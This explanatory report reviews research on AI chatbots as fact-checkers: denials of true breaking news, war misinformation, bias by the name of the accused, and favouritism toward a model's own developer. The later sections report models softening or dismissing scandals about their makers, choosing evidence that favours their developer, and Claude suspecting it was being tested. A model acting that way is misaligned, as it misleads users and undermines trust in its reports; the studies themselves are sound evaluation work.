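US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. When Wired asked about it hours later, ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also denied the capture and suggested that such reports came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

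Wired used a version of ChatGPT whose training data ended in September 2024. It could not check the claim without a web search, but it still gave the verdict "false". CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT answered the same question correctly two days later by searching the web. Chatbots do not search for every question, and the companies do not disclose how the software decides when to search. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and devoted less computing to it. If surprising claims are more likely to trigger such a flag, major changes in the news will get the least careful checks. The same failure could lead a model to dismiss recent bad news about its own developer.

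Judging by plausibility causes similar errors with video. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) found that a model judging clips by their content alone was too sceptical of unusual but genuine events. The model labelled one genuine clip fake after treating 29 February 2024 as a nonexistent date.

### Grok in the Israel–Iran war

Access to live information does not reliably solve the problem. DFRLab collected about 130,000 posts that Grok made about the Israel–Iran war between 12 and 15 June 2025, nearly half of them on misinformation and verification. DFRLab used the posts to map topics and did not score every one for accuracy, so its evidence of errors comes from a few claims that users asked about repeatedly.

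Grok gave 312 replies about an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport. Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of the replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok began citing the note almost immediately and did so 67 times, although other replies still called the footage real. For another AI-generated video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok relied on accurate news reports about the fighting, which made the scene plausible but did not show that the video was authentic.

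Within a few days of giving contradictory verdicts on another new claim, Grok handled a rumour about the Iranian general Esmail Qaani much more steadily. A post with over four million views said he was an Israeli asset and was safe in Israel. In more than 170 replies, Grok consistently said it could not verify this.

### Before and after a fact-check exists

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested how AI models' answers change after it publishes a fact-check. From February 2026, its reporters asked several models a neutral question about each claim just before publishing their fact-check, then asked again afterwards. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4. In August the charity reported 39 major errors from the first five months. Its list has 33 entries from before publication, some covering several models, and six from after.

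In most of the errors, a model accepted a fake or gave real footage the wrong origin. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all said a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window was real. In a few, a model rejected something real, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro said genuine footage of a 2020 market fire was AI-generated. But Full Fact mostly checks claims that turn out to be false or misleading, so its test had little chance of catching a model that rejected true ones. Full Fact also did not report how many answers it collected, so the 39 errors do not give an error rate.

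The models' answers often improved after the charity published its articles. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected itself, and Grok and one Gemini model cited the charity's articles when they corrected other mistakes. Two Gemini models still said a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission was real. Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly denied that he was the mayor of New York.

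OpenAI and Google objected that the charity had used developer interfaces rather than the consumer apps, and Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. Google said that when it retested the same claims on the Gemini website, the site "consistently debunked" them. But by then the charity had contacted Google about the errors and published its fact-checks online, so the retest does not show how the website would have answered before that.

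Both kinds of error occurred after a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of freshly dug graves, which some opposition accounts called AI-generated, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Researchers confirmed the location with satellite imagery, but Gemini and Grok identified the photograph as an old disaster scene from Turkey or Indonesia, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493*. Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro also accepted as real a fake image of the children's funeral that Full Fact debunked. These verdicts did not consistently favour or doubt Iran's account.

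### Fewer refusals, more falsehoods

In NewsGuard's audits of ten leading chatbots, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, while the share of responses repeating a false claim rose from 18% to 35%, The Decoder reported. If all other responses were correct rebuttals, those rose too, from 51% to 65%. But among the questions the chatbots did answer, the share with false information rose from 26% to 35%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the change to developers' decisions to make the models answer more prompts and give them access to the web.

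A chatbot that searches the web can pick up a new falsehood before anyone has rebutted it. During the June 2025 war, a rumour spread that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes taking military aid to Iran. Six days after the first such claim appeared, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about it, and six repeated it as fact. The Grok and Perplexity accounts on X also rated it true.

More recent results are better. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports an August 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard in which popular chatbots mostly debunked false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. AI summaries above search results did worse. Because the test used only false narratives, a chatbot that rejected every surprising claim would have scored perfectly, even if it still denied true events such as Maduro's capture. A fairer test would mix new falsehoods with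 equally surprising true reports, and score "unproven" and "cannot check" separately from "false".

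## Accusations of wrongdoing against companies, officials and states

When a reporter accuses the housing ministry of paying £2 million to a firm owned by the minister's brother, the ministry will almost certainly deny it. An AI fact-checker that gives the denial too much weight will clear guilty ministries as well as innocent ones.

### How much a denial should count

Suppose the reporter's evidence gives the accusation a 30% chance of being true. The ministry would deny it 90% of the time if guilty and 98% of the time if innocent. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the accusation is true after a denial:

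(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.98) = 0.270 / 0.956, or about 28%

The denial hardly changes anything, because guilty and innocent ministries alike nearly always issue one. But a checker might treat it as an independent report from a source that is right 90% of the time. Such a source would clear a guilty ministry 10% of the time and an innocent one 90% of the time, so the result would be very different:

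(0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.030 / 0.660, or about 4.5%

At 4.5%, the checker would probably call the accusation false. The mistake is easy to make because the ministry may well be right 90% of the time in its ordinary publications. If the checker found the denial in two newspapers and counted it as two independent reports, its estimate of the chance that the accusation is true would fall to about 0.5%. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested were prone to this double counting.

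A ministry's denial deserves more weight if a guilty ministry would struggle to produce it. Suppose an accusation has a 30% chance of being true, and the ministry then publishes payment records of a kind that 80% of innocent ministries could provide but only 20% of guilty ones could fake. The chance that the accusation is true falls to about 10%.

A ministry's silence can also be evidence. On the original figures, a guilty ministry says nothing 10% of the time and an innocent one 2% of the time, so a refusal to comment would raise the chance of guilt from 30% to 68%. That result depends heavily on the 2% figure. If lawyers persuaded innocent ministries to keep quiet 10% of the time, a refusal to comment would leave the chance at 30%.

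### Swapping the name of the accused

A checker could also be harder on some accused parties than on others. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) tested for this in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*. They had GPT-5.1 write about 1,000 sentences for each of 12 tasks, with an X in place of a name, and then filled in the names of 984 politicians, 228 countries and territories, and 1,200 companies.

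The audit used sixteen open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere to classify the sentences. The models came out between December 2023 and April 2025. With three languages and four versions of the instructions, the audit produced about 1.9 billion data points.

Three of the tasks involve accusations.

| Accused | What a sentence might describe | Labels, from mildest to harshest |
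|---|---|---|
| Politicians | Undisclosed business ties | Minor lapse, conflict of interest, requires investigation |
| Companies | Executives charged with accounting fraud | No violation, minor, moderate, major, severe, fraud |
| Countries | Policies that keep minorities out of government | Ordinary breach, serious violation |

Each sentence is supposed to contain enough information to settle the label, so the name should make no difference. To measure whether it does, Elbouanani and colleagues gave each label a number of points, with more points for labels that are kinder to the accused. A name's raw score in a sentence is the average number of points, weighted by the model's probability for each label:

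s(e, t) = Σ w(l) × P(l | t, e)

Here e is the name, t the sentence, l a label and w(l) its points. The next step compares the name with all the others in the same sentence:

δ(e, t) = (s(e, t) − μ(t)) / σ(t)

where μ(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation of the raw scores across names. The bias score is the average of δ over all the sentences in a task. A negative score means that the model gave the name harsher labels than it gave the average name for the same conduct.

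In an invented example, the three misconduct labels are worth 3, 2 and 1 points, and a model assigns them probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20% for a senator. The senator's raw score is 0.6 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 2.0. If the average politician scores 2.1 in the same sentence, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the senator's δ is (2.0 − 2.1) / 0.1 = −1.

### Harsher labels for banks, listed companies and Israel

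Western companies scored better than companies from the Global South across the four business tasks (+0.045 against −0.023). Western countries also scored better (+0.277 against −0.053). But when a sentence described wrongdoing, the labels were often harsher for the rich and powerful, which a simple preference for them would not explain.

| Named party | Score on other tasks | Score on accusations |
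|---|---|---|
| Financial firms | +0.103 (product quality) | −0.139 (regulatory violations) |
| Agricultural firms | −0.079 (product quality) | +0.101 (regulatory violations) |
| Israel | +0.149 (average of three tasks) | −0.427 (breaches of international law) |

The models over-accused financial firms of violations relative to the average company, even though they rated the firms' products highly. They also rated European companies well on quality but judged them harshly on violations. They rated African companies poorly on quality but were more lenient about violations. They judged publicly listed companies more harshly on violations than private or state-owned ones.

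The United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom scored poorly on breaches of international law, while Ukraine and Taiwan scored well. North Korea, Syria and Venezuela scored low on every task.

Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that the models treat prominence as a sign of guilt. Journalists and regulators watch a large listed bank more closely than a family farm, so the training data contain more reports of the bank's fines as well as more praise for its services. This would explain most of the results in the table. It would also mean that a checker could be unfair to powerful institutions when judging accusations against them and still trust them too much as sources.

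The results for politicians are harder to interpret. Politicians from the left to the centre averaged +0.040 over four tasks, and those on the right and far right averaged −0.052. Some individual scores were much further from zero, including Donald Trump's −0.87 and Joe Biden's +0.37. The paper says the gap between left and right appears in every task, but also reports that far-right politicians did slightly better than others on leadership. It gives no separate figure for misconduct, so the size of any disadvantage for right-wing politicians facing accusations is unknown.

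### How much the name scores can prove

These scores mostly measure how severely a model rates an offence, not whether it judges the accusation to be true. Every label in the misconduct and international law tasks implies that the accused did something wrong, and only the company task includes a "no violation" label. Israel's score of −0.427 therefore doesn't show that a model would accept a false claim about Israel.

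The scores also don't measure how often a label changed, because they compare each name with the spread across names, which may be tiny. Two results suggest that the effect on final labels was usually small. Most names had about the same accuracy, although North Korea's F1 score was 0.10 below average. Replacing the names with an X also did not change accuracy significantly, but errors in both directions could have cancelled out.

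The sentences also may not determine a single correct label. The models' average F1 score was 0.727 on international law, 0.552 on misconduct and 0.375 on company violations, where they had to choose among six grades. Some of those errors may be reasonable disagreements. One sentence describes coercive policies that restricted minorities' part in government, and a careful reader could call that an ordinary breach or a serious one. If the name changes a model's answer in a close case, that is still a fault, but a less serious one than ignoring clear evidence.

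The team checked the artificial sentences against real text, including 1,200 statements from a collection of fact-checks. For those statements, the correlation between name effects in real and artificial text ranged from 0.57 to 0.97, depending on the model and language. This makes the pattern more likely to carry over to verdicts on real claims.

It is less clear whether this finding would carry over to today's models. Name effects were stronger in larger models than in smaller ones (averaging 0.105 against 0.076), but weaker in instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, than in versions without that training. The effects were more than twice as large in English as in Russian or Chinese. The audit included no models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and it did not examine how models treat accusations against their own makers, which is the subject of *Corporate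 Loyalty* (2026).

### Prestigious employers pay more

AI models can also give a famous company a higher penalty for the same offence. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) gave five models from 2025 a fictional discrimination case modelled on one against Goldman Sachs, varying only the employer's prestige. The models had to decide whether the company was guilty and how much it should pay.

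| Model | Ordinary company | Prestigious company | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | $13.9m | $21.8m | 1.6 |
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | $12.5m | $24.8m | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $8.5m | $17.2m | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $11.9m | $25.1m | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $24.3m | $74.5m | 3.1 |

Liu cites earlier research on human decisions in which prestigious companies paid about three times as much. Most of the models therefore showed the same tendency, but more weakly.

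Liu's result concerns only damages, because Liu gives no figures for how often each model found the company guilty. A model might award more against a prestigious employer without being more likely to accept the employees' claims. Some of the difference is also fair, because a prestigious company is probably richer and American juries can often consider a defendant's wealth when they set punitive damages. The averages are also uncertain, because Liu aimed for only ten valid answers per version and Gemini's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

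Liu also varied the job of someone who had stolen from patients. Earlier research found that people gave high-status defendants about eight months longer in prison. DeepSeek gave a doctor about a year longer than a receptionist. The two ChatGPT models and Gemini gave sentences that differed by about three months at most, and not always in the same direction. Claude gave no usable answers.

### Job titles and documents in personal disputes

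Liu's test identified the accused but included no competing account. *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (Lee, 2026) tested disputes in which each person blames the other. Lee ran each version 200 times on six models in August 2026: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B.

In one dispute, two people had the same eye injury and each held the other responsible. When the prompt gave no occupations, every model treated them equally in all 200 runs. When Lee made one a surgeon and the other a painter, Grok assigned more blame to the painter in 193 runs, Qwen in 171 and Gemini in 146. GPT and Llama still treated them equally, and Claude almost always did. Of the 523 answers that assigned one person more blame, 512 assigned it to the painter.

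This looks like deference to surgeons, but Lee suggests that the job titles may instead imply how the accident happened. A painter might swing a brush into someone's eye, while a surgeon has steady hands. The models would still be inventing evidence, but not necessarily because surgeons have higher status. Replacing the painter with a hospital porter would have been a cleaner test.

In another experiment, a professor and a student each claimed that the other had struck first. One had a bruised face and a medical report. The other claimed to have a broken foot but had no documents. Lee recorded whether the model gave safety advice to one person or both. The table shows how many of the 200 runs gave it only to the person with the report.

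| Model | Student has the report | Professor has the report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61 | 95 |
| Qwen3 235B | 144 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 130 | 3 at most |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 0 |

Gemini and Grok advised both people in nearly every run. In three of the other four models, a report helped the student more than it helped the professor, while in Claude it helped the professor more. In GPT, the professor's report usually led to advice for both people. No single rule, such as "models side with authority", describes these results. The test measures concern for someone's safety rather than belief in their story, so a model could advise the student without thinking that the professor threw the first punch.

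Mentioning evidence can make a model less likely to decide. When Lee asked Claude who should get the last sleeping bag in a disaster, someone with a stiff hand or someone with ringing ears, it declined to choose in 39 of 200 runs. When the person with the stiff hand mentioned having a medical report, it declined in 194. Identifying the two as a surgeon and a nurse brought this back down to 44. If something similar happened in fact-checking, an accuser who produced a document might get a verdict of "not enough evidence" more often than one who didn't.

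### Simulated jurors

*LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI models judge a criminal accusation. It repeated an experiment in which human mock jurors had read an eight-page transcript of a sexual assault trial. The case varied by the defendant's job (dentist or landscaper) and race (Black or White), the number of accusers (one or five), and the time between the alleged assault and the report (5, 20 or 35 years). GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 2,304 judgments in all.

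The models voted to convict in 21% of cases, against 49% for the human jurors in the original experiment. Yet their average estimate of the probability of guilt was slightly higher, at about 64% against 59%, so their threshold for convicting was apparently higher too. That caution suits a criminal court, but the equivalent for a fact-checker is to label an accusation "unproven" rather than "false".

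The number of accusers mattered most. The odds of a guilty verdict were 18 times higher with five accusers than with one. Given the overall conviction rate of 21%, that implies conviction rates of roughly 3% with one accuser and 39% with five. Human jurors also convicted more often with several accusers. Five independent accusers are stronger evidence than one. But a company with 100,000 employees will attract more accusers than a company with 100 that treats its staff equally well, so a checker should consider how many people were in a position to complain.

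Status had a much smaller effect. The dentist was convicted in roughly 23% of cases and the landscaper in roughly 19%, which makes the odds of conviction about 1.25 times as high for the dentist. The human jurors had shown no clear difference. But when the researchers gave o1 two transcripts side by side that differed only in the defendant's status, it picked the low-status defendant as more likely to be guilty. On the same comparison, GPT-4o split evenly and Claude mostly refused to choose. The format of the question can therefore reverse the apparent bias, so testing a checker in only one format can be misleading.

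### Human moderators with and without AI advice

Platforms often leave complaints to human moderators, who may see an AI's suggestion before they decide. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied such decisions with 50 people in China. The material came from Dianping, a Chinese review site where customers post complaints and merchants reply. The researchers wrote the "AI" suggestions, based on the verdicts and reasons of the site's volunteer moderators, and told participants that an AI had produced them. All the findings are therefore about the participants, not about an AI system.

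The team started with 100 real disputes. The site's volunteers had sided with the customer in half of them and with the merchant in the other half. The team then added one sign of power at a time to either side's statement, such as a reference to the platform's rules, a threat or an offer of compensation. Each participant judged 70 disputes, and half of the participants saw the suggestions.

Without suggestions, five of the ten signs moved people towards the merchant: citing rules, threatening consequences, discussing compensation, using expert language and writing at greater length. Discussing compensation had the largest effect, raising the share of "support the merchant" answers by 15.5 percentage points. Several of these signs moved people towards the merchant even when the customer used them. One participant thought a customer's threat was just emotion, while a merchant's sounded official.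 Another thought a merchant's offer of compensation showed sincerity, and a third called a customer's request for a discount unreasonable.

The suggestions had mixed effects.

| Effect of "AI" suggestions | Signs of power |
|---|---|
| Weaker pull towards the merchant | Threats, compensation, length |
| No longer significant | Expert language |
| Stronger pull | Citing rules |
| New pull | Links to outside sources |

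One participant trusted the links more because the AI had supposedly verified them, even though they were empty. Suggestions moved people towards the customer when the reasons given pointed out flaws in the other side's case, but made no significant difference when they only praised the favoured side.

The exact sizes of the two harmful effects, on rules and links in the group with suggestions, are uncertain. The paper prints the same test statistic, 4.375, for these two results and a third, but it fits the reported effect size only for the third. This is probably a copying error, and both effects would be statistically significant whichever figure is correct.

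Some of the shifts may also be sensible, since an offer of a refund is relevant to whether a merchant behaved reasonably. Because the suggestions followed the volunteers' verdicts, the experiment can't show what happens when a real AI gives bad advice. If the model favoured merchants, its suggestions might well strengthen the biases that the experiment's suggestions reduced.

### What models assume about whistleblowers

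An institution that can't rebut an accusation may attack the accuser's motives. Models seem to start with a kinder view of those motives than people do. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, gave five models a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never took place. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups of people, one of 125 and one of 742, had already judged the same story.

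On a six-point scale, the models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the doctor's wish to help others 1.13 points higher than people did and his hostility 1.07 points lower. People considered him equally helpful whether or not he reported the fraud, but every model considered him more helpful if he reported it. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) found broadly the same pattern in Google's Gemma 4 12B and four newer Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1.

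Wu and Shi also used linear probes on Gemma. These are simple formulas that estimate, from a model's internal numbers, how strongly it represents something. They put the probe readings and the model's own ratings on a common scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive outright. When the doctor reported the fraud within the clinic, the internal reading for concern for others was 0.05, but the rating was 0.79. For duty, the reading was 0.69 and the rating was 1.18. For hostility, both were close to zero. Gemma therefore seems to exaggerate the doctor's virtue in its ratings, but the probes didn't detect a hidden suspicion of malice.

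A model's kind view of someone's motives can change quickly. In a similar story about an employee of an insurance company, people who explained his behaviour in their own words mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues 8.5% to 16.3% of the time, depending on what he did. Gemma did so at most 1% of the time. When Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55% and 93%. A ministry might therefore easily change a model's opinion of an accuser by spreading word of a grudge, although this test presented the grudge as a fact, not an allegation.

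Neither experiment shows whether models believe whistleblowers, because both stories present the wrongdoing as fact. A grudge is also weak evidence of whether an accusation is true, because it gives an employee more reason to invent a fraud but also more reason to report a real one.

### No direct test against known outcomes

No published study appears to have directly tested, using real cases with known outcomes, whether AI fact-checkers are fair to whistleblowers, employees or complainants who accuse institutions. Ma and colleagues simulated a company in a case that had a correct answer, but the case was fictional and the party wrongly blamed was an outside supplier.

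Research on British employment tribunals comes closest to testing whether AI systems are biased when they judge accusations against companies. These tribunals decide disputes between workers and employers, and they publish their judgments. Xie, Steffek and colleagues (2024), in *The CLC-UKET Dataset*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predict the results of such cases from the facts and claims. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, assembled 33,158 separate claims and tested systems including the Chinese model DeepSeek. Both teams aimed to measure how well models predict outcomes, not whether the models' mistakes favour employers.

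Overall accuracy can hide such a bias. In Watson and colleagues' data, workers won 13,104 claims and lost 16,174, leaving aside procedural and other outcomes. A model that always sided with the employer would be correct on about 55% of those claims. A fair test would report separate error rates for claims that workers won and claims they lost.

The judgments are also a poor substitute for the evidence a checker would see at the time. Judges write them after deciding the case, so the wording often indicates the result. Experts noticed such clues in 26% of the claims Watson and colleagues used for testing. A simple model given only 200 revealing phrases, such as "respondents failed to", predicted outcomes better than law PhD students. Researchers would need the forms that workers and employers filed before the hearing, which are rarely available.

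With those forms, researchers could replace a large company's name with that of a small firm or a government department, and add or remove the employer's denial, to see whether the AI system's verdict changed. They would have to base the reference verdicts on the tribunal's findings of fact rather than on who won, because a tribunal can dismiss a claim that was filed too late even if everything the worker alleged was true.

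## How models treat the controversies of their own developers

An AI fact-checker may have to judge accusations of wrongdoing against the company that made it. A model shows developer partiality when it treats bad news about its own developer more favourably than bad news about other companies. Lennart Finke and Stephen Casper measured this in *Corporate Loyalty* by asking 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories.

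### How the study chose stories and scored answers

The companies were Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Each had at least three models on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, and enough press coverage to supply stories. Finke and Casper used three models from each company, including its oldest and newest main models. For OpenAI these were GPT-4o, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b.

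To find stories, the team searched two years of New York Times articles and popular links on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, up to April 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the results for relevance, controversy and risk to the company's reputation, and grouped articles about the same event. The team kept up to 50 of the most damaging stories per company, 193 in all, and added 17 that outside experts suggested. The search had found only ten suitable stories about DeepSeek and two about Alibaba, so the team added five more about DeepSeek and ten more about Alibaba by hand. They dropped 19 stories because they couldn't get the full text, which left 206.

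The 25 prompt templates each combined a story with a question a user might ask. Some were requests for a summary or for a score from 0 to 10 of how bad the company looked. Others were questions about whether to boycott the company, leave a job there or replace its leaders.

AI judges from the same seven companies graded the answers from 1 to 5 on three scales: how favourable the language was, how favourable the content was, and how much damaging information the answer left out. The content scale depended on the question. For the boycott question, an answer got 1 for recommending a boycott and 5 for advising against it. An answer's score was the average of its three grades.

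One story was a blog post about Grok looking up Elon Musk's posts before answering questions on Israel and Gaza. Asked how the user should treat xAI differently as a result, Grok 4.3 called the episode a "transient reasoning quirk" and recommended no changes. Another story reported OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data. DeepSeek V4 Pro replied that this was no reason to regulate DeepSeek more, since OpenAI was a competitor facing lawsuits over its own data collection.

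The paper presents these as extreme examples, chosen because they scored furthest above the statistical model's predictions. Even so, DeepSeek's points are relevant, and an impartial model might have made them too, so detecting partiality requires comparing many answers about many companies.

### Separating partiality from leniency

A high score can come from a lenient model or a mild story. An invented example compares company C's models with everyone else's, using scores from 0 (least favourable) to 1 (most favourable).

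| | Stories about C | Stories about other companies |
|---|---|---|
| C's models | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Other companies' models | 0.45 | 0.50 |

C's models are 0.10 more favourable about C than about other companies. The other models are 0.05 less favourable about C, which suggests that C's stories are slightly worse than average. Partiality is the difference between these two gaps:

(0.60 − 0.50) − (0.45 − 0.50) = 0.15

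If C's models were 0.20 more lenient about every company, their scores would be 0.80 and 0.70, and partiality would still be 0.15. If C's stories were milder, both scores in the first column would rise by about the same amount, and partiality would again be unchanged.

The study's statistical model makes the same comparison across all the models and stories at once, and also allows for judges and templates:

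Y = μ + α(i) + β(j) + γ(k) + ν(t) + θ(c) × χ + ε

Y is the score of one answer and μ is the overall average. The next four terms adjust for how lenient model i is, how mild story j is, how generous judge k is, and how favourable the answers to template t tend to be. The template adjustment matters because one template prompts the model to find reasons why the news "matters less than it sounds". χ is ½ if the story is about the company that made the model and −½ if it isn't, so θ(c) is the extra favourability that company c's models show towards their own maker. ε is whatever remains unexplained.

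To test whether chance could explain the estimates, Finke and Casper fitted the model without θ, shuffled the unexplained remainders among similar answers, and estimated θ again, a million times over. They had preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and methods before running it. They made a few corrections afterwards, such as reversing two templates' content scales, which were upside down in the registered code.

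### Four companies with partial models

| Company | Partiality | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | +0.148 | +0.135 to +0.161 |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 | +0.065 to +0.099 |
| Anthropic | +0.047 | +0.031 to +0.064 |
| OpenAI | +0.036 | +0.023 to +0.048 |
| Alibaba | +0.004 | −0.015 to +0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to +0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to +0.002 |

For each of the first four companies, an estimate this large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tries, even after correcting for testing seven companies. The effects are modest. A partiality of 1 would span the judges' whole five-point scale, so xAI's 0.148 is about 0.6 of a point and OpenAI's 0.036 is about 0.14. The study detected no partiality for Alibaba, Meta or Google, though their intervals are consistent with a small effect, probably no larger than OpenAI's.

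The newest model was the least partial in all four affected companies.

| Company | Newest model | Other two models |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4.3: 0.130 | Grok Build 0.1: 0.130; Grok 4.20: 0.183 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro: 0.048 | R1: 0.065; V3.2: 0.133 |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 0.037 | Sonnet 4.6: 0.047; Sonnet 4: 0.057 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 0.031 | GPT-4o: 0.032; gpt-oss-120b: 0.047 |

This is weak evidence that partiality is declining. GPT-5.5 is practically tied with GPT-4o, OpenAI's oldest model in the study, and Grok 4.3 is practically tied with Grok Build 0.1. DeepSeek's partiality roughly doubled between R1 and V3.2 before it fell. The preregistered plan also did not include the comparison between individual models.

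### Checking the result

The study's results are weaker for some companies because it had few stories about them, with at most 15 about DeepSeek and 12 about Alibaba. The shuffling procedure treats answers as independent evidence, although many discuss the same story, so the intervals are probably too narrow for predicting how the models would treat other news. If Alibaba's models protect the company only on certain topics, the study could easily have missed it with only a dozen stories.

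Finke and Casper consider their estimates suitable for comparing companies, but some companies' bad news was more serious than others'. In the wider pool of coverage from which they drew the stories, Gemini rated xAI's coverage 6.8 out of 10 for controversy on average, and Alibaba's 2.0. A model has more room to soften a scandal than a minor embarrassment, so part of xAI's lead may reflect how serious its news was. This can't be the whole explanation, because Meta's coverage scored 5.1, well above Anthropic's 2.8, and Meta's models showed no partiality.

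A model may also doubt a story because the event happened after its training data ended. The team adjusted for this, and no company's estimate moved by more than 0.002.

The AI judges don't seem to have caused the result either. They weren't told which model had written an answer, and judges from each company rated that company about as favourably as other judges did. A judge's preference for its own model's writing style would have raised that model's scores on every company's stories, so the subtraction would have removed most of the effect. These checks don't establish that human readers would have given the same grades.

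Awareness of being tested is harder to rule out as an influence on the results. In at least 23 answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7 suggested that it was being tested, for instance on whether it would accept "fabricated documents" that made Anthropic look bad. This suspicion could raise measured partiality by giving Claude a reason to dismiss bad news about Anthropic, or lower it by making Claude more careful. Finke and Casper mention such added care as a possible reason for the newest models' lower figures.

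### Favourable discussion and false verdicts

A model can favor its developer without getting a fact wrong. Only two of the 25 templates contained a direct question about whether the story was accurate, and the paper doesn't report the results for those two separately. The estimate for xAI therefore doesn't show that Grok is more likely to label a true story about xAI as false.

The estimates also can't show whose answers are closer to the truth. In the invented table, C's models may judge C too favorably, or the other models may judge it too harshly. C's models might also have learned relevant facts that the others did not.

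The study's closest measure of verdicts is a keyword search for answers in which a model suspected a story was made up. Claude models did so in 22% of answers about Anthropic stories and 9% of answers about other companies' stories. Dismissing genuine news as fake is a factual error, like ChatGPT's denial that US forces had captured Maduro. But the paper doesn't report how often other companies' models doubted the same Anthropic stories. If they also did so 22% of the time, the cause would be the stories themselves rather than bias toward Anthropic.

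A small experiment on actual verdicts found no such loyalty. *All Rise, Part 2*, a blog post from May 2026, had AI models act as jurors in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Each model judged the case twice, once with information about who had made it and once without. GPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all ruled mainly for Altman. Grok ruled against Musk, the founder of its developer, xAI, and did so more firmly when it had that information, though with so few runs the difference could be chance. GPT's ruling for OpenAI does not show whether it favors its developer, because models with no tie to OpenAI reached the same conclusion.

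A better test would use claims that courts or regulators have settled, with equal numbers of true and false claims about each AI company. Researchers could then fill the two-by-two table with error rates instead of favourability scores. If Grok rejected 20% of true accusations against xAI and 10% of those against other companies, while other models rejected 10% of both, Grok's verdicts would favour xAI by ten percentage points.

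### Other tests of favouritism

No direct replication of the study appears to have been published. The nearest independent test is in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), which looked for cases in which a model's own preferences affect answers that should be neutral. Models were asked for the probability that the "AI bubble" would burst within five years, and were told that the user was thinking of investing in a particular AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT's answers didn't favour OpenAI, and Gemini's were slightly unfavourable to Google.

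Naming a company might reasonably affect this forecast if the model takes the question to be about that company's prospects. Gemini's reasoning often discussed Google specifically, which largely explains its result. A second question was less open to this interpretation because it was about the likelihood that *any* company would reach human-level AI with language models. It included a post that criticised such models and tagged an AI company. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave more optimistic answers when the tagged company was Anthropic.

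Favouritism can also affect which evidence a model presents. In another test, a user was deciding whether to leave an interesting job at one AI company for a better-paid but duller one at another, and asked only for relevant research. One published paper argues that employees can make their own jobs more interesting, which is a reason to accept the duller job. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper were also slightly more favourable to moving when the offer came from Anthropic. A fact-checker that selected evidence like this could mislead people even if every citation was accurate.

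Most models warned users about a possible bias in less than 1% of their answers to the job question. Fable 5 mentioned a conflict of interest in 55% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 6% when Anthropic was the current employer.

These findings agree with *Corporate Loyalty* about Anthropic and Google but not about OpenAI, whose partiality was the smallest of the four. They don't provide a fair ranking of the companies, because Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude and so were more likely to find its weaknesses. The largest estimates, for xAI and DeepSeek, still come from a single study.

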